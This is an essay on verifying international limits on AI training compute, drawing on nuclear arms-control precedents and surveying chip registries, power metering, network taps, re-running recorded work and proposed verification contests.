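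The two governments then agreed to a Joint Verification Experiment. They set off one explosion in Nevada on 17 August 1988 and another near Semipalatinsk in Kazakhstan on 14 September, and scientists from both countries measured each one. The experiment let them compare CORRTEX with seismic readings of the same explosions. It also gave the United States its own on-site measurement of a Soviet explosion, which it needed to calibrate its seismic formula.

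In Nevada, CORRTEX gave a yield of 155 to 163 kilotons, above the treaty limit, while distant Soviet seismometers gave 140, which the Soviet news agency TASS said was the planned yield. The CORRTEX reading was within its stated error of 30%, but the experiment gave the American side little evidence that CORRTEX was better than seismology. The White House nevertheless announced that the experiments had demonstrated CORRTEX's effectiveness, according to the Reagan Library (1988). It did so on the day of the second explosion, which left almost no time to analyse the second result.

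Negotiators finished new verification rules in 1990. For any test planned above 50 kilotons, the other country could measure the yield on site and from three seismic stations on the host's territory. If the host held fewer than two such tests in any of the first five years, the other country could instead measure two of its largest tests below that threshold. For an explosion with an unusual layout, it could demand a standard one for comparison, because CORRTEX, the on-site measurement method, was reliable only in familiar conditions.

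To guard against spying, the rules also required visitors to bring two identical sets of their main recording equipment. The host chose one for the measurement and kept the other for up to 30 days to examine it. The visitors could not rig one set without risking that the host would pick it for inspection, and the host never had to open the set in use. After the explosion, the visitors made two copies of the data, and the host chose which one to keep.

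The US Senate approved the treaty unanimously on 25 September 1990, and it took effect on 11 December. *Joint Verification Experiment*, from the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, credits the experiment with building the confidence that made ratification possible. Viktor Mikhailov, who led the Soviet technical team in Nevada, thought the experiment's main result was personal contact with American nuclear physicists.

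Van der Vink and Paine, however, argue that calibrated seismometers would have worked about as well, and that the real obstacle was that several American administrations did not want to restrict testing further. CORRTEX needs a prepared hole beside the bomb, so it cannot detect secret tests, as verifying a complete ban would require. That limitation suited those administrations. The two accounts are compatible. The experiment answered an objection that had held up the treaty, at a time when both governments wanted it answered. It is a weaker precedent for routine inspection, because the United States never used the new procedures on a Soviet explosion. The last Soviet test took place seven weeks before the treaty took effect.

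Officials in the debate also made a mistake that could recur with AI. They described a method accurate to within a factor of two as if it let the Soviet Union test at 300 kilotons without being caught. In fact, a 300-kiloton explosion had less than one chance in forty of being measured at 150 kilotons or below, and a cheat could not know in advance whether the estimate would be too high or too low. This reasoning assumes random errors, so it is less reassuring for a power meter in a data centre, where an operator can deliberately choose calculations that use little energy.

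### Iraq's undeclared programme

The IAEA's 1965 system covered only the reactors and materials that a state or its suppliers had placed under inspection. A state could accept inspection at one reactor and build bombs with material from another. Three countries still had agreements of this type at the end of 2006, according to an IAEA statement reproduced by the Acronym Institute.

After the Non-Proliferation Treaty took effect in 1970, members without nuclear weapons had to accept "comprehensive" agreements covering all their nuclear material. Iraq had such an agreement, but in 1991, after the Gulf War, inspectors discovered that it had a secret weapons programme. Some of the work took place at Tuwaitha, a research centre where the IAEA regularly checked declared reactor fuel.

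The inspectors were measuring the material that Iraq had declared, so more accurate measurements would not have helped. The IAEA's board responded in May 1997 with a model for additional agreements, which give inspectors more information and access to more places. The response took six years, and each state then had to agree separately. Undeclared data centres would be the equivalent problem for AI.

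### Counting chips and measuring their use

Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes an international AI agency modelled on the IAEA. The supply chain for AI chips is more concentrated than the nuclear one. Many of its steps involve only one to three companies, whereas each dual-use item controlled by nuclear suppliers has between 6 and 59 manufacturers. Chips are also separate objects with serial numbers, so, like fuel assemblies, they should be about as easy to register in a large building as in a small one, given enough inspectors.

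Belfield proposes letting countries import advanced chips only if they accept inspection. The IAEA's early safeguards were a similar bargain, attached to the reactors and materials it supplied. But import conditions give little leverage over the United States, which designs most of the chips, and their leverage over China shrinks as China produces more of its own. The 1988 experiment is a closer precedent for these two countries, because it involved rivals that could each build the technology without the other's help.

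It is harder to establish what the chips are doing. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues judge that states could not yet verify an agreement regulating data centre computations, but probably could after five years of serious effort. They say the difficulty of making credible claims about computation is fundamentally new.

Measuring computation by its power use has the same long-standing problem as measuring plutonium at reprocessing plants, because a given percentage error can hide more at a larger site. Inspectors who doubt a plutonium measurement can repeat it, but a finished calculation leaves only its output and any records someone kept.

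Good records could give AI inspectors an advantage here, because a re-run can match a recorded job exactly, leaving no percentage error that grows with the size of the site. Harack (2026), in *AI Verification*, adds that both sides can read every byte of an inspection program and design it to keep none of the data it examines, which they cannot do with a human inspector. They would still have to trust the machine running the program, so for the most sensitive work Harack suggests a secure, neutral data centre overseen by both sides. The two-set rule from 1990 could help with simpler equipment such as network taps.

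The nuclear precedents involved much smaller jumps in scale than compute monitoring would need to reach the frontier. A large modern power reactor produces about 3,000 megawatts of heat, 30 times the IAEA's limit in 1961. The 1961 rules generally exempted reactors below 3 megawatts, a thousandth of the modern reactor's output. A thousandth of Colossus 2 would be 1,500 H100e, far more than researchers have used in any published monitoring experiment. The American and Soviet scientists tested their instruments on explosions close to the treaty limit, so they did not have to extrapolate.

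The IAEA also had more time. The agency took three years to extend its first system to large reactors. The capacity of the largest AI site would grow 36-fold in that time if it kept growing at the recent rate of 3.3-fold a year. Belfield acknowledges that the nuclear regime took decades to build, and that the case for copying it would be much weaker if algorithms improved greatly or training could be spread over many sites.

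The amount of plutonium needed for a bomb has also changed little since 1961, while the compute needed for a given AI ability may be falling by a factor of three each year. AI inspectors would therefore have to look for smaller and smaller training runs, even as data centres grow.

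## What carries over from a few chips to hundreds of thousands

Researchers have used satellite images to study the world's largest AI sites, but the images do not show what the chips are computing. They have also tested methods that could show this, but only on a handful of chips or in simulation.

| Method | Largest trial so far | Hardware | Tried against an operator who hides? | Still needed at the frontier |
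|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite images | A site of 1.5 million H100e | Real | No | Evidence from inside the buildings |
| Readings that chips report | 8 chips | Real | Yes, by the detector's designers | Readings the operator cannot forge; recordings from newer chips and larger runs |
| Fast probe on a power cable | 1 chip | Real | Yes, by the designers | A probe for every chip, or a way to share one |
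| Slow meter on a whole facility | One data centre | Simulated | Yes, in simulation | Recordings from a real site; tests against strong power smoothing |
| Re-running recorded work | A model of 4 billion parameters (inference) or 117 million (training) | Real | In part: providers that swap in another model | Records covering every chip; versions for Huawei's and Google's chips |
| Network taps | One 400-gigabit link | Real | No | Cheaper hashing hardware; protection for thousands of cables |
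| Erasing memory | A Raspberry Pi | Real | No | A way to stop and wipe all connected servers together |
| Complete system (Lucid) | 16 chips, in preparation | Real | Planned, by an independent team | Results; a way to install and check thousands of devices |

No row combines a large real cluster with somebody trying to cheat.

### What does not depend on size

If a monitoring method fails a test on sixteen chips, that is stronger evidence about how it would perform at the frontier than if it passes. An attack that defeats the method on one server will probably work on every similar server at a large site, whereas a method that withstands the attack may still fail there because there are too few inspectors.

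Much of the procedure carries over unchanged. An operator has to commit to its records before it learns which ones the verifier will check, whether it has one rack or ten thousand. The format of job lists and receipts can stay the same, and so can the list of attacks to test for.

Large sites also make some parts of monitoring easier. About 16 million H100e were running worldwide at the end of 2025, so at most 160 sites could have had 100,000 or more. The same capacity could make up a million clusters of 16 H100e each. An inspectorate could keep permanent staff at 160 sites, and satellites would help it find any that a government had not declared.

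A large site can also better afford the fixed costs. At $35,000 per chip, Cankaya's ideal of spending less than 1% of the hardware's cost on verification would allow about $500 million at a site the size of Colossus 2, but only $5,600 at a sixteen-chip cluster. The Institute for Progress (IFP) cites a RAND estimate that a data centre secure enough to protect models from foreign states would cost $37–50 million as a proof of concept and $277–345 million at a larger scale. Unlike a university, a frontier operator could pay for such a facility to re-run samples.

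### Six layers of evidence

In a report published by the research organisation RAND, Baker and colleagues considered only large-scale compute so that rules on frontier models would not intrude on smaller projects. They describe six ways of gathering evidence, or "layers", each of which could in principle confirm compliance by itself. They do not say how each layer would change with the size of a site, but the last column gives an answer suggested by the trials so far.

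| Layer | Main strength | Main weakness | At a larger site |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | The most detailed view of what chips do | The verifier may not trust the supplier, and insecure chips may need replacing | The same design works in every chip |
| Network taps | Can fit existing chips | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware | More cables to tap and guard |
| Power and other sensors, with re-runs | Can fit existing chips | Probably need separate, trusted computers | The same percentage error hides more work |
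| Whistleblower programmes | Need no new technology | Depend on how many people know and how loyal they are | More people who might report |
| Staff interviews | Need no new technology | Depend on whether staff can lie undetected | More people to question |
| National intelligence | A state may be able to act alone | Other countries cannot easily check the findings | A large site is harder to hide |

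Several layers together should be much stronger than one. If three layers each had a 50% chance of missing a violation, and their failures were unrelated, all three would miss it only one time in eight. But some failures would be related. A guard who lets an operator lay a cable around a network tap might also let the operator run a power line around the meter. Whistleblowers and intelligence agencies would fail for different reasons than instruments do, so adding them probably helps more than adding another instrument.

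### Five years of serious effort

Harack and colleagues, in a report led from the University of Oxford, deliberately chose assumptions that make the problem hard. They assumed that developers would be able to train large models across many small sites with little loss of efficiency, and that better algorithms might greatly increase what a given amount of compute can do. They also assumed that militaries and intelligence agencies would use AI for secret work, and that an agreement might have to cover it.

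Their five-year estimate for verifying rules on data-centre computation takes all of this into account. One way to verify such rules would be to combine single-purpose verification devices in data centres with a jointly inspected data centre like the one Harack suggests. They rate an agreement to pool AI resources as verifiable now, because members of a joint institution can usually see how it uses their contributions. A shared project like the one Abecassis and colleagues propose would therefore be easier to verify than a limit on rivals' own training.

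Harack and colleagues assumed five years when they compared types of agreement, so the figure is not a measured rate of progress. They also write of "a few years". The effort has hardly begun. IFP estimates that barely 50 people in the world work on technical AI verification, even by what it calls optimistic measures. Meanwhile, leaders of OpenAI and Anthropic have suggested that AI could be doing all of their companies' AI research by 2028. AI tools may speed up the engineering, but they are less likely to speed up negotiating agreements or hiring guards.

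For an earlier deal, IFP says governments would have to rely on intelligence agencies and on blunt measures such as large-scale inspections or shutting down data centres. An agreement to stop all work at a site is easier to check than one that permits some kinds of work, because a data centre that gives off no heat is not training any models.

### New chips and finer distinctions

Chips change faster than inspectors can test instruments on them. Chips sold in the past year account for around three-fifths of all the AI computing power ever sold, so a detector validated only on older chips would cover about two-fifths of that power. Frontier developers tend to get the newest chips first. Inspectors could require manufacturers to supply samples of each new chip before general sale, but they would still need recordings from a large cluster.

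Negotiators may also want to distinguish between kinds of work that metering can't tell apart. *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026), a proposal from the AI Futures Project, would have companies regularly report how much compute they use for AI research, safety research and outside customers, and have third-party auditors check the reports. A training run that tests a safety technique can have the same power use and network traffic as one that tests a way to make models more capable, so auditors would have to read the code or the plans behind it.

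Lifland wants this detail because delaying large training runs may not be enough. Researchers would keep finding better methods during the delay, and a company could apply them all at once when a run went ahead. Other developers might also steal those methods. He would therefore prefer a cap on the share of compute used for AI research, for example 10%. That would be harder to monitor than a ban on large runs, because a company can divide research into thousands of small experiments with no common rhythm in their power use.

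Secrecy also becomes a bigger problem, because that code may contain a frontier company's main advantage over its rivals. If an intelligence agency also uses the chips, the operator may not be allowed to admit inspectors at all.

### Training spread over several sites

Large sites are easy to find, but a developer could avoid inspection by linking many small ones. Moving enough data between them is the difficulty. Suppose two sites train a model with a trillion parameters and exchange one 16-bit number per parameter after every step. If a step takes two seconds, each site must send 2 terabytes in that time, so the link has to carry 8 terabits per second in each direction, the capacity of twenty 400-gigabit connections. If the sites exchange results only once in a hundred steps, a fifth of one connection is enough.

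Inspectors might notice the heavier traffic but could easily miss the lighter traffic. Exchanging results less often may make training less efficient, and it would also weaken the shared rhythm in power use that meters at several campuses could otherwise detect.

How far this undermines an agreement depends on the size at which monitoring starts. If a developer keeps every site just below that size, these are the numbers it would have to link for a 90-day run at 40% utilisation:

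| Largest unmonitored site (H100s) | Sites for 10^24 FLOP | Sites for 10^26 FLOP | Sites for 5×10^26 FLOP (Grok 4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 20 | 2,000 | 10,000 |
| 750 | 1 | 43 | 210 |
| 5,000 | 1 | 7 | 32 |

A developer would struggle to link 2,000 sites in secret, because supplying and maintaining them would take thousands of people, but one company could probably link seven. An agreement that limited training runs to 10^26 FLOP would therefore have to cover sites far too small to complete a run of that size alone. Some of those sites would be in countries that had never trained a frontier model, so a deal between the United States and China would soon need other governments' consent.

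### Chips that nobody declares

Meters and taps work only where they are installed, and the amount of undeclared compute may be large. Epoch AI's median estimate is that 660,000 H100e of chips had been smuggled into China by the end of 2025. Together, these chips could perform about 2×10^27 FLOP in 90 days, four times the compute of the Grok 4 run. They are presumably spread among many owners, which would make it difficult to use them all in a single run but also makes them hard to find.

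Inspectors could approach this as their nuclear counterparts approach plutonium:

**chips unaccounted for = chips made − chips registered − chips certified as destroyed**

Serial numbers make an exact count of chips possible in principle, but an error of just 1% in the roughly 20 million H100e sold by the end of 2025 would be 200,000 H100e, more than a run like Grok 4's requires. An exact count would also require China to open Huawei's production records.

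IFP recommends that the US Commerce Department build a registry from American chipmakers' sales records. It also wants Congress to pass the Chip Security Act, which would require a way to verify where AI chips are without exposing what they compute. IFP wants American intelligence agencies to look for sites that both measures miss by combining satellite and infrared images, intercepted communications, informants and supply-chain records, much as they track nuclear material to support the IAEA.

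A complete register for one country would still miss the computing power its companies rent elsewhere. According to IFP, the White House has asserted that the Chinese developer Moonshot AI used a cloud service to train Kimi K3 on Nvidia GB300s in Thailand. If so, an inspector with access to every data centre in China would not have found that run. IFP therefore argues that a verification arrangement cannot ignore third countries, and that those with national AI institutes should help develop verification techniques.

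Baker and colleagues suggest treating a government's refusal to let inspectors into a suspected site as a sign of a violation, as in nuclear inspection. This gives an honest government a reason to cooperate, but it works less well if the government also has a military secret to protect at that site.

### Who would let the inspectors in

Employees of the leading frontier developers have started asking for tools of this kind. In *Pacing the Frontier*, a statement published on 28 July 2026, they asked the US government to "support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools needed" to pace automated AI development. They argued that every company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone.

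Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reported that more than 1,200 people had signed the statement by the next day, including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. The signatories did not ask any company to slow down yet, and a statement by employees does not oblige OpenAI or Anthropic to admit a verifier. One signatory, Ilya Sutskever of Safe Superintelligence, warned that a bad implementation could make things worse, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic CEO, tech leaders signal ‘real AI risk’*.

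In September, Amodei went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) and called for slower gains in capability. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* sets out his plan. Each company would give outside evaluators permanent access like an employee's, companies in democracies would agree on common standards, and governments would then seek a global arrangement. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, agreed that pacing was necessary.

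Anthropic and then OpenAI promised to admit such evaluators. But the commentator thezvi writes in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that neither company has given them the full access it promised, partly to protect its intellectual property. If companies that volunteered for this struggle to give access to evaluators in their own country, inspectors from a rival state will find it much harder to get.

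The US government's main programme for frontier AI predates the statement and deals with models rather than chips. An executive order in June 2026 directed officials to design a framework under which developers give the government access to new models for up to 30 days before release (De Mooy, 2026, *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*). Conner (2026) found in *The Many Open Questions* that the framework was still unpublished in October. The November rule on remote access does concern chips, but it restricts Chinese customers and does not develop tools that both countries could trust.

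President Trump has opposed slowing down. At a summit in Washington in September, he and President Xi Jinping agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents and a dialogue on risks. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reported that Trump said afterwards that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes" and that he was "not looking to open it up". InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026) reported that the White House did not say which incidents the channel would cover or what information the two sides would share.

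The two presidents met again in Shenzhen in November. Beforehand, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the dialogue to include an exchange of methods for testing models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Afterwards, he said the leaders had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks included this agreement. The topics announced so far do not include chip monitoring. IFP recommends adding it, starting with which verification technologies each country would accept and whether the two would inspect each other or use a third party.

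Congress may be more willing than the president to regulate AI. In *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, Wiblin expects the president to veto a strong AI bill. Overriding the veto would take 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate, and Democrats will have at least 250 and 56. But he sees signs that whistleblower protection for AI staff could win enough votes to override a veto. Whistleblower protection is one of Baker and colleagues' six layers of verification, and it needs no new hardware.

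*How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) suggests starting with domestic rules and extending them internationally later. This order would help with verification because the US government already has legal power over American operators and could get auditors into a frontier site without a treaty. The auditors would learn how such a site works, but they would learn less about catching a hostile state, which doesn't face the risk of prosecution that a company does if it lies to its own government.

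Countries that want American chips have a different reason to admit a verifier. Baker and colleagues point out that checks on how exported chips are used could replace some outright bans. The operator of a data centre in Malaysia might accept meters and taps in exchange for an export licence, years before an American developer would accept them from China.

### Steps between a rack and a full site

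IFP proposes that government, industry and philanthropists form a consortium to get the technology ready. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department's AI testing body, would help lead it. One of the consortium's first jobs would be to provide hardware. A single modern server can cost hundreds of thousands of dollars, a rack-sized system over $3 million, and an ideal cluster for prototypes perhaps tens of millions.

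The consortium would then hold a contest. Several teams, which could include companies and national AI institutes, would each get a cluster drawing less than a megawatt and run real AI work on it. They would sign mock agreements about how to use their chips. The organisers would pay prizes to teams that broke an agreement without being caught or proved that another team had broken one. Smaller prizes would reward faster cryptographic proofs and better ways to classify work from chip readings.

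| Step | Scale | What it should show |
|---|---|---|
| Amodo's pilot | One rack of H200s | Whether taps and re-runs work together |
| Lucid's testbed | 16 chips | Which forgeries and bypasses succeed |
| IFP's contest | Several clusters of up to roughly 750–1,200 H100e | How often cheats get caught and honest teams get accused |
| Public observatory, starting with Alps | About 10,000 chips | Whether the signs of training grow with the cluster as theory predicts |
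| IFP's verifiable data centre | Not specified | What a complete system costs and how it stands up to professional attackers |
| Lifland's audited reports | All of a company's compute | Whether auditors can account for every chip |

The contest would need many rounds. To show with 95% confidence that a method catches at least 95% of hidden runs, the organisers would need it to catch 59 hidden runs in a row. To show with the same confidence that fewer than one honest job in a thousand raises an alarm, they would need about 3,000 honest jobs without a false alarm. These results would apply to future cheats only if those cheats were no cleverer than the contestants.

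A trial on about 100,000 H100e would be a useful step between Alps, which is about a tenth of that size, and Colossus 2, which is about fifteen times that size. The large European gigafactories are supposed to reach about 100,000 H100e in their second phase, and the governments paying for them could allow for monitoring trials in the contracts.

Lifland's audits would instead start with a company's entire fleet and whatever evidence auditors could get at first. The company could then let them install tested instruments at one building. A single building at Meta's GB200 site, for example, has enough chips for a run above 10^26 FLOP in 90 days. Auditors there would monitor recent chips and an operator's real workload, neither of which a sixteen-chip H100 testbed can provide.
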